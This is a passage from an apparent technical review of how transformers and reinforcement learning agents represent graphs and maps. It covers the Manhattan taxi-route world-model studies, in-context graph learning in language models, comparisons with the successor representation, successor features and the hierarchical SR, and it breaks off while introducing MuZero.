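The graphs in the previous section were small or artificial. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn the map of a real city in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each street labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training route lists an origin, a destination, the direction of each move and a token that marks the end. It leaves out the intersections in between, so a network can predict the moves well only if it tracks where the earlier moves have led.

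The researchers built three datasets. The first contains the shortest path between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contains shortest paths after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks of up to 100 moves, with the destination recorded as wherever the walk stopped. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on each dataset to predict the next token.

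### Judging a map by its routes

All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the next moves they rated most likely were legal, meaning that they followed a real street. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, with the random-walk network at 99%. But a legal next move is weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

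Two places on a map may allow the same next move and differ only several moves later, so the researchers tested longer continuations. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so whatever is legal after one is legal after the other. The network generates 30 continuations after the first route and passes only if it gives every token in them a probability above 1% after the second route as well. The distinction test checks whether the network allows different continuations when the places or destinations differ. In the detour test, the researchers replace some of the network's moves with other legal ones.

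| Training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, 1% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

When the random-walk network was forced to take its lowest-rated legal move 75% of the time, only 51% of its routes were valid.

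Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections and had the network generate a route for each. Their algorithm drew the real streets wherever a route followed them. Where a route made an impossible move, the algorithm added the false street that let the rest of the route continue for longest. The random-walk network's map contained streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over others. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

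### A readable map inside the network

Routes alone can't show whether a network has a bad map or uses a good one badly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) therefore examined the activations of the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting vector is the network's code for that intersection. To read the network's location on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

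The researchers tested whether the network uses these codes by editing them. Suppose the taxi is one move from its destination and has to go north. From another intersection, also one move away, it would have to go east. The researchers made a single edit at layer 11, subtracting the code for the first intersection and adding the code for the second. If the network relies on the code, it should now choose east. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the edit produced the new correct move in more than half of the scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, it worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the code of a random intersection and 0% without an edit.

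The codes also contain the legal moves. When Beckmann and colleagues passed an intersection's average vector from layer 31 straight to the network's output stage, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones for 99.4% of intersections. Knowing which moves are legal isn't enough to determine where each one leads, so the researchers used two further tests to examine that.

In the steering test, researchers added an intersection's code to a prompt with its other details averaged out, then gave the network a move and measured which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%, out of more than 4,500 candidates. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict the code of the intersection reached by moving that way. On intersections left out of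 training, the probes predicted the correct one for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi didn't take.

The network also seems to track its position one step at a time rather than recounting every move from the origin. When the researchers erased position information from all the earlier points on a route of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the network's current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when they kept only the most recent earlier position and 91.7% when they kept the last six. When they instead erased the codes for the earlier moves, it was still 99.0%. So the network mostly takes recent positions and applies the latest move, as an agent would with a labelled edge.

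### The goal compass

The network has to choose among the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that it also encodes the direction from the taxi's current position to its destination, which they call a goal compass. They sorted training routes into 16 groups by this direction, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages to define a plane in the residual stream where the angle gives the direction. At layer 16, the median error in this angle was 18.1° on new routes.

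Changing the compass changes the taxi's direction. When the researchers set it to a chosen direction at each move and allowed up to 12 legal moves, the taxi's overall heading again differed from that direction by a median of 18.1°. Removing the compass made the taxi less likely to reach distant destinations. The table gives the share of routes that reached the destination.

| Distance to destination | With compass | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
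|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5% of the taxi's moves were still legal, but it wandered past its destination. The street map and the compass therefore have separate functions, and a researcher can damage one while leaving the other almost intact.

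Another direction in the residual stream controls how direct the taxi's routes are. The network normally imitates the random walks it was trained on, so its routes average 3.7 times the length of the shortest path. Shifting activations along this direction cut that to 1.26 times, but the share of routes that ended at the destination fell from about 95% to 89%. The network had evidently learned enough to take fairly direct routes, even though its training data contained few of them.

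### How overlapping codes cause illegal moves

The network has a good map but still makes illegal moves because its intersection codes overlap. There are about 4,500 codes, and 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, a cosine similarity of about 0.67. Writing one position into the residual stream therefore also partly activates the codes of other intersections.

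Suppose the network encodes its true position with a strength of 500. A neighbouring code with a similarity of 0.67 then has a strength of 335, so noise has to add more than 165 before the wrong code is stronger than the true one. For an unrelated code, with a similarity of 0, noise would have to add more than 500. If the signal drops to 170, these margins shrink to 56 and 170, and noise that was harmless before can make the network act as if it were at another intersection, even an unrelated one.

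The layout of the codes limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections. For 91% of intersections, the code is closer to the average code for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. If the network confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and its record of recent positions can then correct the mistake. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had found that sequence models adapted to new tasks as though states with the same legal next moves were alike, and they treated this similar tendency as a weakness. The taxi network's codes group intersections by legal moves but also distinguish individual intersections.

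The signal is weakest in situations that training rarely covered. Training routes start a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs used to reconstruct the map are a median of 32 moves apart. On those longer routes, the taxi is sometimes still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 moves. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the states on the test routes, but 57.4% of the routes that left the street network left it from one of these states. Repeated detours put the taxi in a similar situation.

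This may also explain why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the control. A random error in a correct route changes one move, and the rest of the route still fits the real streets. If the network represents its location incorrectly, its next moves fit the wrong place, and the algorithm has to add a nonexistent street to connect them. Beckmann and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

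To test whether a stronger position signal would repair the routes, they added the code for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair removed about two-thirds of the illegal routes, which is strong evidence that poor localisation caused many of them. It can't be used to fix the network in practice, because the experimenter has to supply the true position. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, some perhaps because the taxi ran out of moves or stopped in the wrong place. The remaining failures therefore either had other causes or came from position errors that the repair couldn't correct.

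In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the network had correctly located both routes at their shared intersection. The failures arose in the continuations from that intersection. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. In the farthest group, 30 continuations contain about 2,500 tokens. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, about 92% of pairs would fail. The test is therefore very sensitive to rare errors on long routes, and a low score doesn't show that the network confused the starting points.

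Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world model in terms of the sequences a network accepts, and the random-walk network still does not meet that definition. But the new evidence contradicts the further inference that the network's internal map must be as incoherent as the map reconstructed from its routes.

### What different routes teach

The results are quite different for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on these networks and on two smaller random-walk networks from a later study. The second column shows the share of intersections the researchers could decode with at least 90% accuracy. The third shows the share for which editing the position worked in more than half of the scenes. The compass column shows how far the taxi's heading was from the direction they set.

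| Network | Intersections decoded | Position edit works | Next intersection found by probe | Exact set of legal moves | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° |
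| Random walks, small, with next-latent training | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° |

Networks trained on shortest paths learned to navigate usably but formed a poor map of the streets, while training on random walks produced both usable navigation and a better map. Differences in size and data can't fully explain this. The network trained on plain shortest paths was smaller and had far less data, but the noisy shortest-path network had the same architecture as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, counting repeats.

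A likelier reason is that predicting shortest paths takes less knowledge of the map than predicting random walks. Shortest paths to a given destination usually leave an intersection by the same exit, so a network can predict many moves from the direction of the goal and the taxi's recent heading. A random walker may take any legal exit, so to predict its next move well, the network has to know which exits are legal and divide its probability among only those. The shortest-path data also contain few examples of recovering from a wrong turn, since optimal routes have no wrong turns. A predictive map has a similar gap because it leaves out moves its policy never makes.

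Part of the contrast comes from how position was measured. In the plain shortest-path network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had found with their own probe. Comparing averages identified it only 53.9% of the time. The network therefore does track its position, though in a less regular form. Although the probe identified the intersection more accurately, edits along its directions redirected the taxi less often than edits along the averages (20.5% against 35.5%).

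Random walks can teach the network which direction the destination is in, even though the walker isn't trying to get anywhere, because the prompt reveals where the walk will end. If a walker on a line is two steps west of the end point with ten steps left, six of those steps must go east and four west, so the next step has a 60% chance of going east. With four steps left from the same position, three must go east, and the chance is 75%. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) derives the same rule for walks on an open grid, where the best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the end point and the number of steps left. The taxi network isn't told how many moves remain, but averaging over the possibilities still favours moves towards the destination.

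The order of learning fits this account. Beckmann and colleagues trained another small network on random walks. After 3,000 updates, it predicted the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections and had a compass error of 20.5°, but they could then decode only 21.8% of intersections with 90% accuracy. That figure reached 95.1% after 30,000 updates, and success with detours also rose greatly over the rest of training. A network can thus learn roughly which way to go, and which moves are allowed, well before it can reliably tell similar intersections apart.

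### Training a network to predict its next state

Changing the training objective can also improve the map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a small network that predicts the transformer's final activations at the next point from its current ones and the next token. Training penalises errors in this prediction as well as in the usual token prediction, which encourages the transformer to keep everything it needs about the past in its current activations. In the taxi task, the next token is a move, so the small network has to learn how each move changes the taxi's situation.

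On random walks, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. The remaining false streets in the reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Teoh and colleagues trained narrower networks for six passes through the data instead of one and tested them on shorter journeys. Training a network to predict several future tokens also reached 95% on the detour test, so that improvement isn't unique to predicting activations.

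Of the two small networks in the table above, the one trained with the added objective scored higher on the street probe, with 94.8% accuracy compared with 81.9%. It scored lower on the steering test, where the correct next intersection was among the top five for 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% without the objective. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more, partly because steering scores also fell late in ordinary training while most other measures improved. They suggest that the steering test, which supplies only one earlier position, becomes less suitable as the network comes to rely on several. That is plausible, but the evidence for better street encoding still comes from one kind of measurement, and the new objective trains something very close to what the probe measures. Behaviour differed little between the two networks, with success under forced detours rising from 77.5%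 to 78.5% with the objective.

Changing the training objective can't make up for unsuitable routes, either. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the shortest-path data. Predicting eight tokens ahead and matching later activations raised the compression score only from 0.11 to 0.14. Predicting further ahead can also teach a model false shortcuts. In a small example with the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurred in its data. C and D both lead to E, so training on the shared outcome made them partly interchangeable. In the paper's larger graphs, training the model to match later activations as well reduced these false shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

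### Single steps or long-run predictions

The street tests are good evidence that the random-walk network encodes single-step transitions with their action labels. The researchers supply an intersection and a move, and different moves lead to different next intersections. An ordinary SR has no action labels, so it can't distinguish between the moves, but an SR over state-action pairs could. The network also needs the effect of each move to update its position, which supports the same conclusion.

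How the network stores these transitions is less certain. It might have something like a separate entry for every street, or the codes might be regular enough that "go north" changes many of them in a similar way, which would help the probes succeed at intersections they weren't trained on. A linear readout can predict the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections very accurately from their codes (R² = 0.988), so the codes contain some large-scale geometry. Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the network uses those coordinates.

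The compass covers longer distances, but it isn't an SR. It gives the direction to one destination, which the network could calculate from two sets of coordinates without predicting any visits. An SR could also favour moves towards the destination, and in a fairly regular street grid it would usually agree with the compass. They would differ where one-way streets force the taxi to start by driving away from its destination. Researchers could use such cases to check whether the network's goal signal follows the straight-line direction or the expected route.

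No one has compared the network's activations with the expected number of visits to each intersection. The closest measurement, made for another purpose, comes from Beckmann and colleagues. They removed the signal for the true position and found that, when the network was working normally, activity for intersections one to three moves away was only 25% stronger than for the rest of the map. If the same codes represented a row of the SR, the nearby intersections should stand out more. This is evidence against a strong SR in that part of layer 18, but the network could have one in other layers or in a different code.

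Training on single moves doesn't rule out long-run predictions, either. The small transformers in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* encoded enough about position and time to predict the rest of a walk, although they were trained only to predict the next step. In next-latent training, each state is trained to predict the next one, which may itself contain predictions. Temporal-difference learning similarly copies later rows of an SR into earlier ones.

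A direct test for the SR would compare intersections two moves ahead with those much farther away. For a random walker with two exits at every intersection and γ = 0.9, the SR entry for a place two moves ahead is at least 0.2, while the one-step matrix entry is zero unless a street leads there directly. Finding these values with a probe would not show how the network stores them, so researchers would also have to edit a single street. Edits so far have changed the taxi's position or orientation, but none has closed a street.

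## Graphs that language models learn from their prompt

The taxi network learned one city during training and stored the map in its weights. A language model can also learn a new graph from a single prompt. Its weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so anything it learns about the graph must be in its activations.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, introduced a widely used test. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words that a random walk visited. As the walk grew longer, the model assigned more probability to the current word's neighbours on the grid. They also averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. The 16 points formed a slightly distorted grid.

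When the days of the week were placed around a ring in shuffled order, the two strongest directions in the model's representations kept the ordinary order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict each day's new neighbours.

Park and colleagues measured how far apart neighbouring words were in the activations. This distance reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, which suggested to them that the model learns the structure before using it. They also proved that if vectors minimise this distance without all collapsing together, their main components are the graph's spectral embedding. The plots therefore fit both a transition graph and an SR.

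### What copying and averaging explain

A model can also solve the task with a simpler mechanism, by finding earlier appearances of the current word and copying the word that came next. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" is a valid next word whenever "apple" appears again. Park and colleagues calculated how accuracy would improve if copying needed only one or two earlier appearances, and Llama's accuracy followed a different curve. This result doesn't rule out copying that needs more appearances.

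Transformers can copy in this way with an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads use this to find the words that followed earlier appearances of the current one. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, switched off these heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. The grid still appeared without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

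The previous-token heads could produce the grid by averaging. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation becomes a mixture of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. In the corridor A–B–C, the vectors for A, B and C become A + B, B + ½A + ½C, and C + B. The new vector for B is exactly halfway between the other two, even if the original vectors were random. Arditi applied one round of this mixing to 16 random vectors and recovered the four-by-four grid. A plot can therefore show the layout of a whole graph even when the vectors only contain information about immediate neighbours.

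One round of mixing does not explain why the grid appears only after many words. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. The averages stabilise as the walk gets longer, and each layer averages them again. If a layer gives equal weight to a word and its neighbours, a pattern with eigenvalue λ in the one-step matrix T is multiplied by (1 + λ)/2 at each layer. For λ = 0.5, about 18% remains after six layers. The SR with γ = 0.9 also gives that pattern about 18% of the weight of the coarsest one, although finer patterns fade faster under repeated averaging than in the SR. A deep network can therefore build something that resembles an SR from single steps, much as the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues does.

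Yang and colleagues assumed a fixed form of attention rather than deriving it, but that form accounted for more than 70% of the attention they measured. Their theory predicts that averaging will smooth out errors. When 1% of the steps jumped to random words, Llama's predictions eventually contained no such jumps, but a model that picked the most frequent successor would ignore them too.

The grid may be more than a by-product. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions that carried the grid for one arrangement of words, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses information along the grid directions, but this does not show that it uses the layout, because those directions also help distinguish the 16 words, which a copying circuit must do to find the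 right word.

### Comparing activations with the SR and the one-step matrix

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) compared the two forms directly in an older model, Llama 3 70B. Llama read random walks of 401 words on a graph with three communities of five nodes. Every node had four neighbours, so even a perfect model could predict the next word only 25% of the time. Llama averaged 24.3%.

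Demircan and colleagues analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of features, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. Single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. For each state, the researchers found the features that best matched its columns in the SR and in T. The average correlation across states peaked at 0.62 for the SR and 0.49 for T. Features also matched the temporal-difference error used to learn an SR (0.60) better than the surprise of each step (0.18).

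These figures are weaker evidence for an SR than they appear. The SR counts the present visit, so its entry for the current word is large, whereas T's is zero. The table shows how well three simple features would match each matrix on this graph, assuming fully learned matrices and γ = 0.99, the value Demircan and colleagues give.

| What the feature responds to | Correlation with the SR | Correlation with T |
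|---|---|---|
| The current word only | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| The current word plus the average of its neighbours | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| The one-step probabilities | 0.65 | 1.00 |

A feature that only identifies the current word would match the SR almost as well as Llama's best features did. One round of neighbour averaging, which involves only single steps, would match it even better. The error signal has a similar bias early in learning, because if an SR starts with zeros everywhere, its first error is 1 for the state the agent is in and 0 for every other state.

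The correlations with T are also hard to interpret. Llama predicted the next word almost perfectly, so it must have computed something very close to T, yet its best features had a correlation of only 0.49 with T. Picking the best of up to 8,192 features separately for each state raises the correlations for both matrices. Demircan and colleagues also compared all the activations at once, without picking features, and the SR again matched them better than T did. But the SR still gets an advantage from the current word in that comparison.

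Switching off the feature that best matched the SR's error signal lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and blurred the three communities in the next layer. So the feature, or something mixed in with it, matters for prediction. In their two tasks with rewards, the researchers also switched off poorly matching features as a control, which had much less effect, but they report no such control for the graph. Switching off a feature that helps the model copy neighbours could do the same damage.

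The walks always chose among neighbours at random, so the experiment couldn't test how the features depend on the policy. Walks that usually went clockwise would show whether the features reflect how often each step occurs or only which steps are possible. To separate T from the SR, researchers would instead need to remove the current word's contribution and compare states two or more steps away.

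### Evidence for more than copying

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-27B could generalise to word pairs it had not seen in its prompt. Each of the 16 nodes in their hidden grid stood for four words, and the prompt showed one of the four at random on each visit to the node. They withheld certain pairs of words from neighbouring nodes. The model still favoured valid neighbours on these pairs, though less strongly than when it had seen them.

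A circuit that copies only exact pairs couldn't do this. However, the four words at each node were related in meaning, such as four animals. A model that had seen "rain" before "dog" might also predict "cat" after "rain" because "dog" and "cat" already have similar vectors. Assigning unrelated words to each node would better test whether the model infers the hidden grid.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When the two were mixed equally and used the same 16 words, their layouts appeared in separate principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The researchers argue that copying would produce a single blend. But principal components are perpendicular by construction, and the researchers' measure of distance between neighbours, where lower is better, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 with a longer context.

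Their interventions are more informative because they show that activations can carry a signal for which graph applies. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations for a ring prompt moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards those for the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the final activation of a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt. This made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt, which they take as evidence against pure copying. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, and the transplanted activation may already have contained predictions copied from it. Their conclusion that the model copies and infers structure in parallel is plausible, but this experiment does not establish it.

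### Relations stated in words

Prompts can also state links outright, which makes it easier to test whether a model stores them separately. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then asked about relations that the prompt only implied. Larger models usually answered correctly, even when the names were made up.

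The researchers tested when a model combines the links by replacing its activations for the second statement with activations from another prompt. That prompt began "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol the sister of Alice. If the model works out Carol's place in the family as it reads, the replacement should make it answer "sister". If it stores separate links and combines them when asked, it should answer "granddaughter".

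Across models and tasks, the answers mostly followed the separate links. In some cases, especially with family trees, they shifted towards the relation from the other prompt, so the models sometimes also use relations they have combined in advance.

This is close to editing a single edge, because one link differs, the stored information about the next link stays the same, and the answer that depends on both changes accordingly. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a similar prompt. The models then treated Eve as both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. They evidently store each person's place in the structure separately from the name, like a node whose label can be changed.

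The study tested labelled links against a system of coordinates, not against the SR. An ordinary SR, without labels, would be the same in both prompts, so it couldn't distinguish a sister from a granddaughter. The results are good evidence that the models keep labelled links, but they don't rule out an SR alongside them. The structures were also tiny, with two stated links among three people.

### Using the map for a new task

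A model might represent a graph but be unable to do much with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13b. The models predicted valid next words when they continued a walk through the graph directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. Their activations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. One would expect this pattern from a copying circuit, which works best when the current word comes immediately before the answer.

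In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the word two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The leading eigenvectors of a grid vary with row and column, so a model that could use the geometry in its activations should have had much of the information it needed. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid was only about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. Picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33% on the one-step rule. Most models did much better when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself.

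Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned maps are largely inert, meaning that the model encodes them but cannot use them for other purposes. The activations for the example words reflected the grid less faithfully than those for the same words in the walk, so the map may not have reached the part of the prompt where the model had to use it. The model's failure to use the map rules out neither a transition graph nor an SR, because a model could store either and be unable to retrieve it.

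The researchers also tested GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some of these models did well when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so the difficulty was in recovering and using the layout. Hints about the layout also helped. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, and the results don't show a limit on what language models can do.

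The same caution applies more strongly to CogEval, an earlier set of tests of cognitive maps in language models. The 2023 paper on CogEval, by Momennejad and colleagues, is subtitled "No emergent planning". Momennejad also led the 2017 revaluation experiments. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites the CogEval paper and proposes a modular architecture for planning.

The evidence best supports the view that pretrained models represent a graph as a set of single links and combine them when needed. That evidence comes mainly from small structures stated in words, tested in open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The format is less certain when the prompt contains a random walk, because copying, repeated averaging and a stored SR can all produce similar activations. Current models may also work differently when they reason at length. Qin and colleagues point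 out that a model can consult the text it writes, so it can reorganise its map while answering.

A prompt version of the two-chain test could distinguish some of these possibilities. The prompt would show the original chains, then only the new steps from 3 to 6 and from 4 to 5, and end with a question about where state 1 leads. In a standard language model, later words cannot change the activations at earlier ones, so a prediction stored when the model first read about state 1 would still point to state 5. A model that joined the current links when asked would answer 6. One version of the test would have to prevent written reasoning, because a model that writes down each step can build the graph in its own text.

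## How objectives and experience shape the maps of reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can only infer how a pretrained language model stores a graph, but they can build a reinforcement learning agent with either a predictive map or an explicit graph. They can also change what the agent learns to predict, or where it goes while learning, and see how its map changes. Agents with predictive maps and agents with one-step models both depend on past behaviour, though for different reasons.

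### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced successor features, which replace the SR's states with features such as the number of bolts a robot picks up. If φ is the list of features at each step and w lists what each feature is worth in the current task, the reward is φ · w. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted sum of φ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value of the action is

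Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

If φ has one entry per state, with a 1 for the state the agent is in, ψ is an SR over state-action pairs. For a new task in the same environment, the agent only needs new weights.

The agent can also store successor features for several policies, one for each task it has learned. In a new task, it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the highest-scoring action. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They proved that, if the predictions are exact, the agent does at least as well in the new task as it would by following any one of the stored policies.

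Suppose a warehouse robot can turn left into a room with 10 bolts, turn right into a room with 10 nuts, or go straight into a corridor that leads to a depot with 8 of each. Each move takes one step, the run ends when the robot reaches either room or the depot, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot has learned one policy for collecting bolts and one for collecting nuts. From the corridor, the bolt policy turns back to the bolt room, because 10 bolts two steps away are worth 8.1 and 8 bolts one step away are worth 7.2. The nut policy turns back to the nut room for the same reason. The table compares the robot's score for each first move with the move's true value if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards.

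| First move | Score, nuts worth 3 and bolts 1 | True value | Score, both worth 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right | 27 | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| Corridor | 21.9 | 25.9 | 7.3 | 13.0 |

When nuts are worth three times as much as bolts, the robot immediately makes the best choice and goes right. When both are worth the same, it goes left or right and misses the depot. Its predictions about the old policies are correct, but both of those policies would turn back in the corridor. If the robot started in the corridor, it would go to the depot, because it would need only one step that differs from the old policies. A locked door would also mislead it, as a change of route misleads an ordinary SR agent.

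Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the agent can lose. The limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the closest weights the agent has learned. With both parts worth 1, the limit is about 226, while the robot loses about 4. The limit is therefore more useful for comparing the risk of different tasks than for predicting the loss in any one.

In their first experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies directly. In the second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so during training it was also learning to predict what it needed to reach those 8.

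Newer agents cover many more policies. Carvalho and colleagues describe networks that take a description of the policy as an extra input. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains forward-backward representations, which also remove the need to choose features by hand. One network encodes the starting state, the action and the policy, and another encodes the future state. The product of their outputs estimates how often the policy will visit that state, relative to how common the state is in a reference set. Given a new reward, the agent calculates which of these policies to follow. In a warehouse, for example, one of them could visit the depot. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as near-optimal behaviour for any reward with little or no extra computation.

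### A map built from longer actions

Building the map from longer actions also makes it depend less on one policy. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (Yu and Lengyel, 2026) uses options, which are routines with their own policy and stopping point, such as walking to the next doorway. When a goal moves, many single steps may change, but the agent often still has to leave the room by the same door.

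To create the options, Yu and Lengyel take the leading eigenvectors of a random walk's SR. Each option moves the agent towards higher values of one eigenvector and stops at a peak. The Hierarchical Successor Representation (HSR), H, then satisfies

H = B + GH, so H = (I − G)⁻¹B.

B(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ before the current action or option ends, and G(s, s′) is the discounted probability that it ends at s′. If every action lasts one step, B is I and G is γT, which gives the ordinary SR. The HSR still depends on the policy that chooses among the options, but the options stay the same when the goal changes.

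In a four-room maze, agents learned to reach a goal 10 steps away and then a new one 18 steps away. The HSR changed significantly less than the SR between the two tasks, and agents that used its rows as features adapted to the new goal more efficiently. The SR agents could choose from the same eight options, so the options alone can't explain the difference.

Yu and Lengyel also averaged the HSRs from several training tasks and broke the average down into non-negative features, which were especially active at doorways. Agents learned faster with these features than with features from an SR averaged over the same tasks. These agents did about as well as one using generalised policy improvement, and combining the two methods worked better still.

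These experiments used small mazes and a separate row for every state, and the main transfer tests kept the routes fixed. If a doorway closed, both the options and the HSR would need updating. The method makes a predictive map less sensitive to a change of goal, but it doesn't give the agent a graph from which it can delete one edge.

### Why a one-step model can depend on the policy

A transition graph should avoid this problem, because an action's result doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it. But the agent has to learn those results from experience, and its policy determines what it experiences.

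MuZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, shows how a training objective can limit planning. It encodes its current situation as a vector, and a network predicts the next vector and the reward for each action. MuZero searches through these predictions to choose a move. The model therefore works like a graph with labelled edges, but it is trained to predict rewards, values and action choices, not the next observation.

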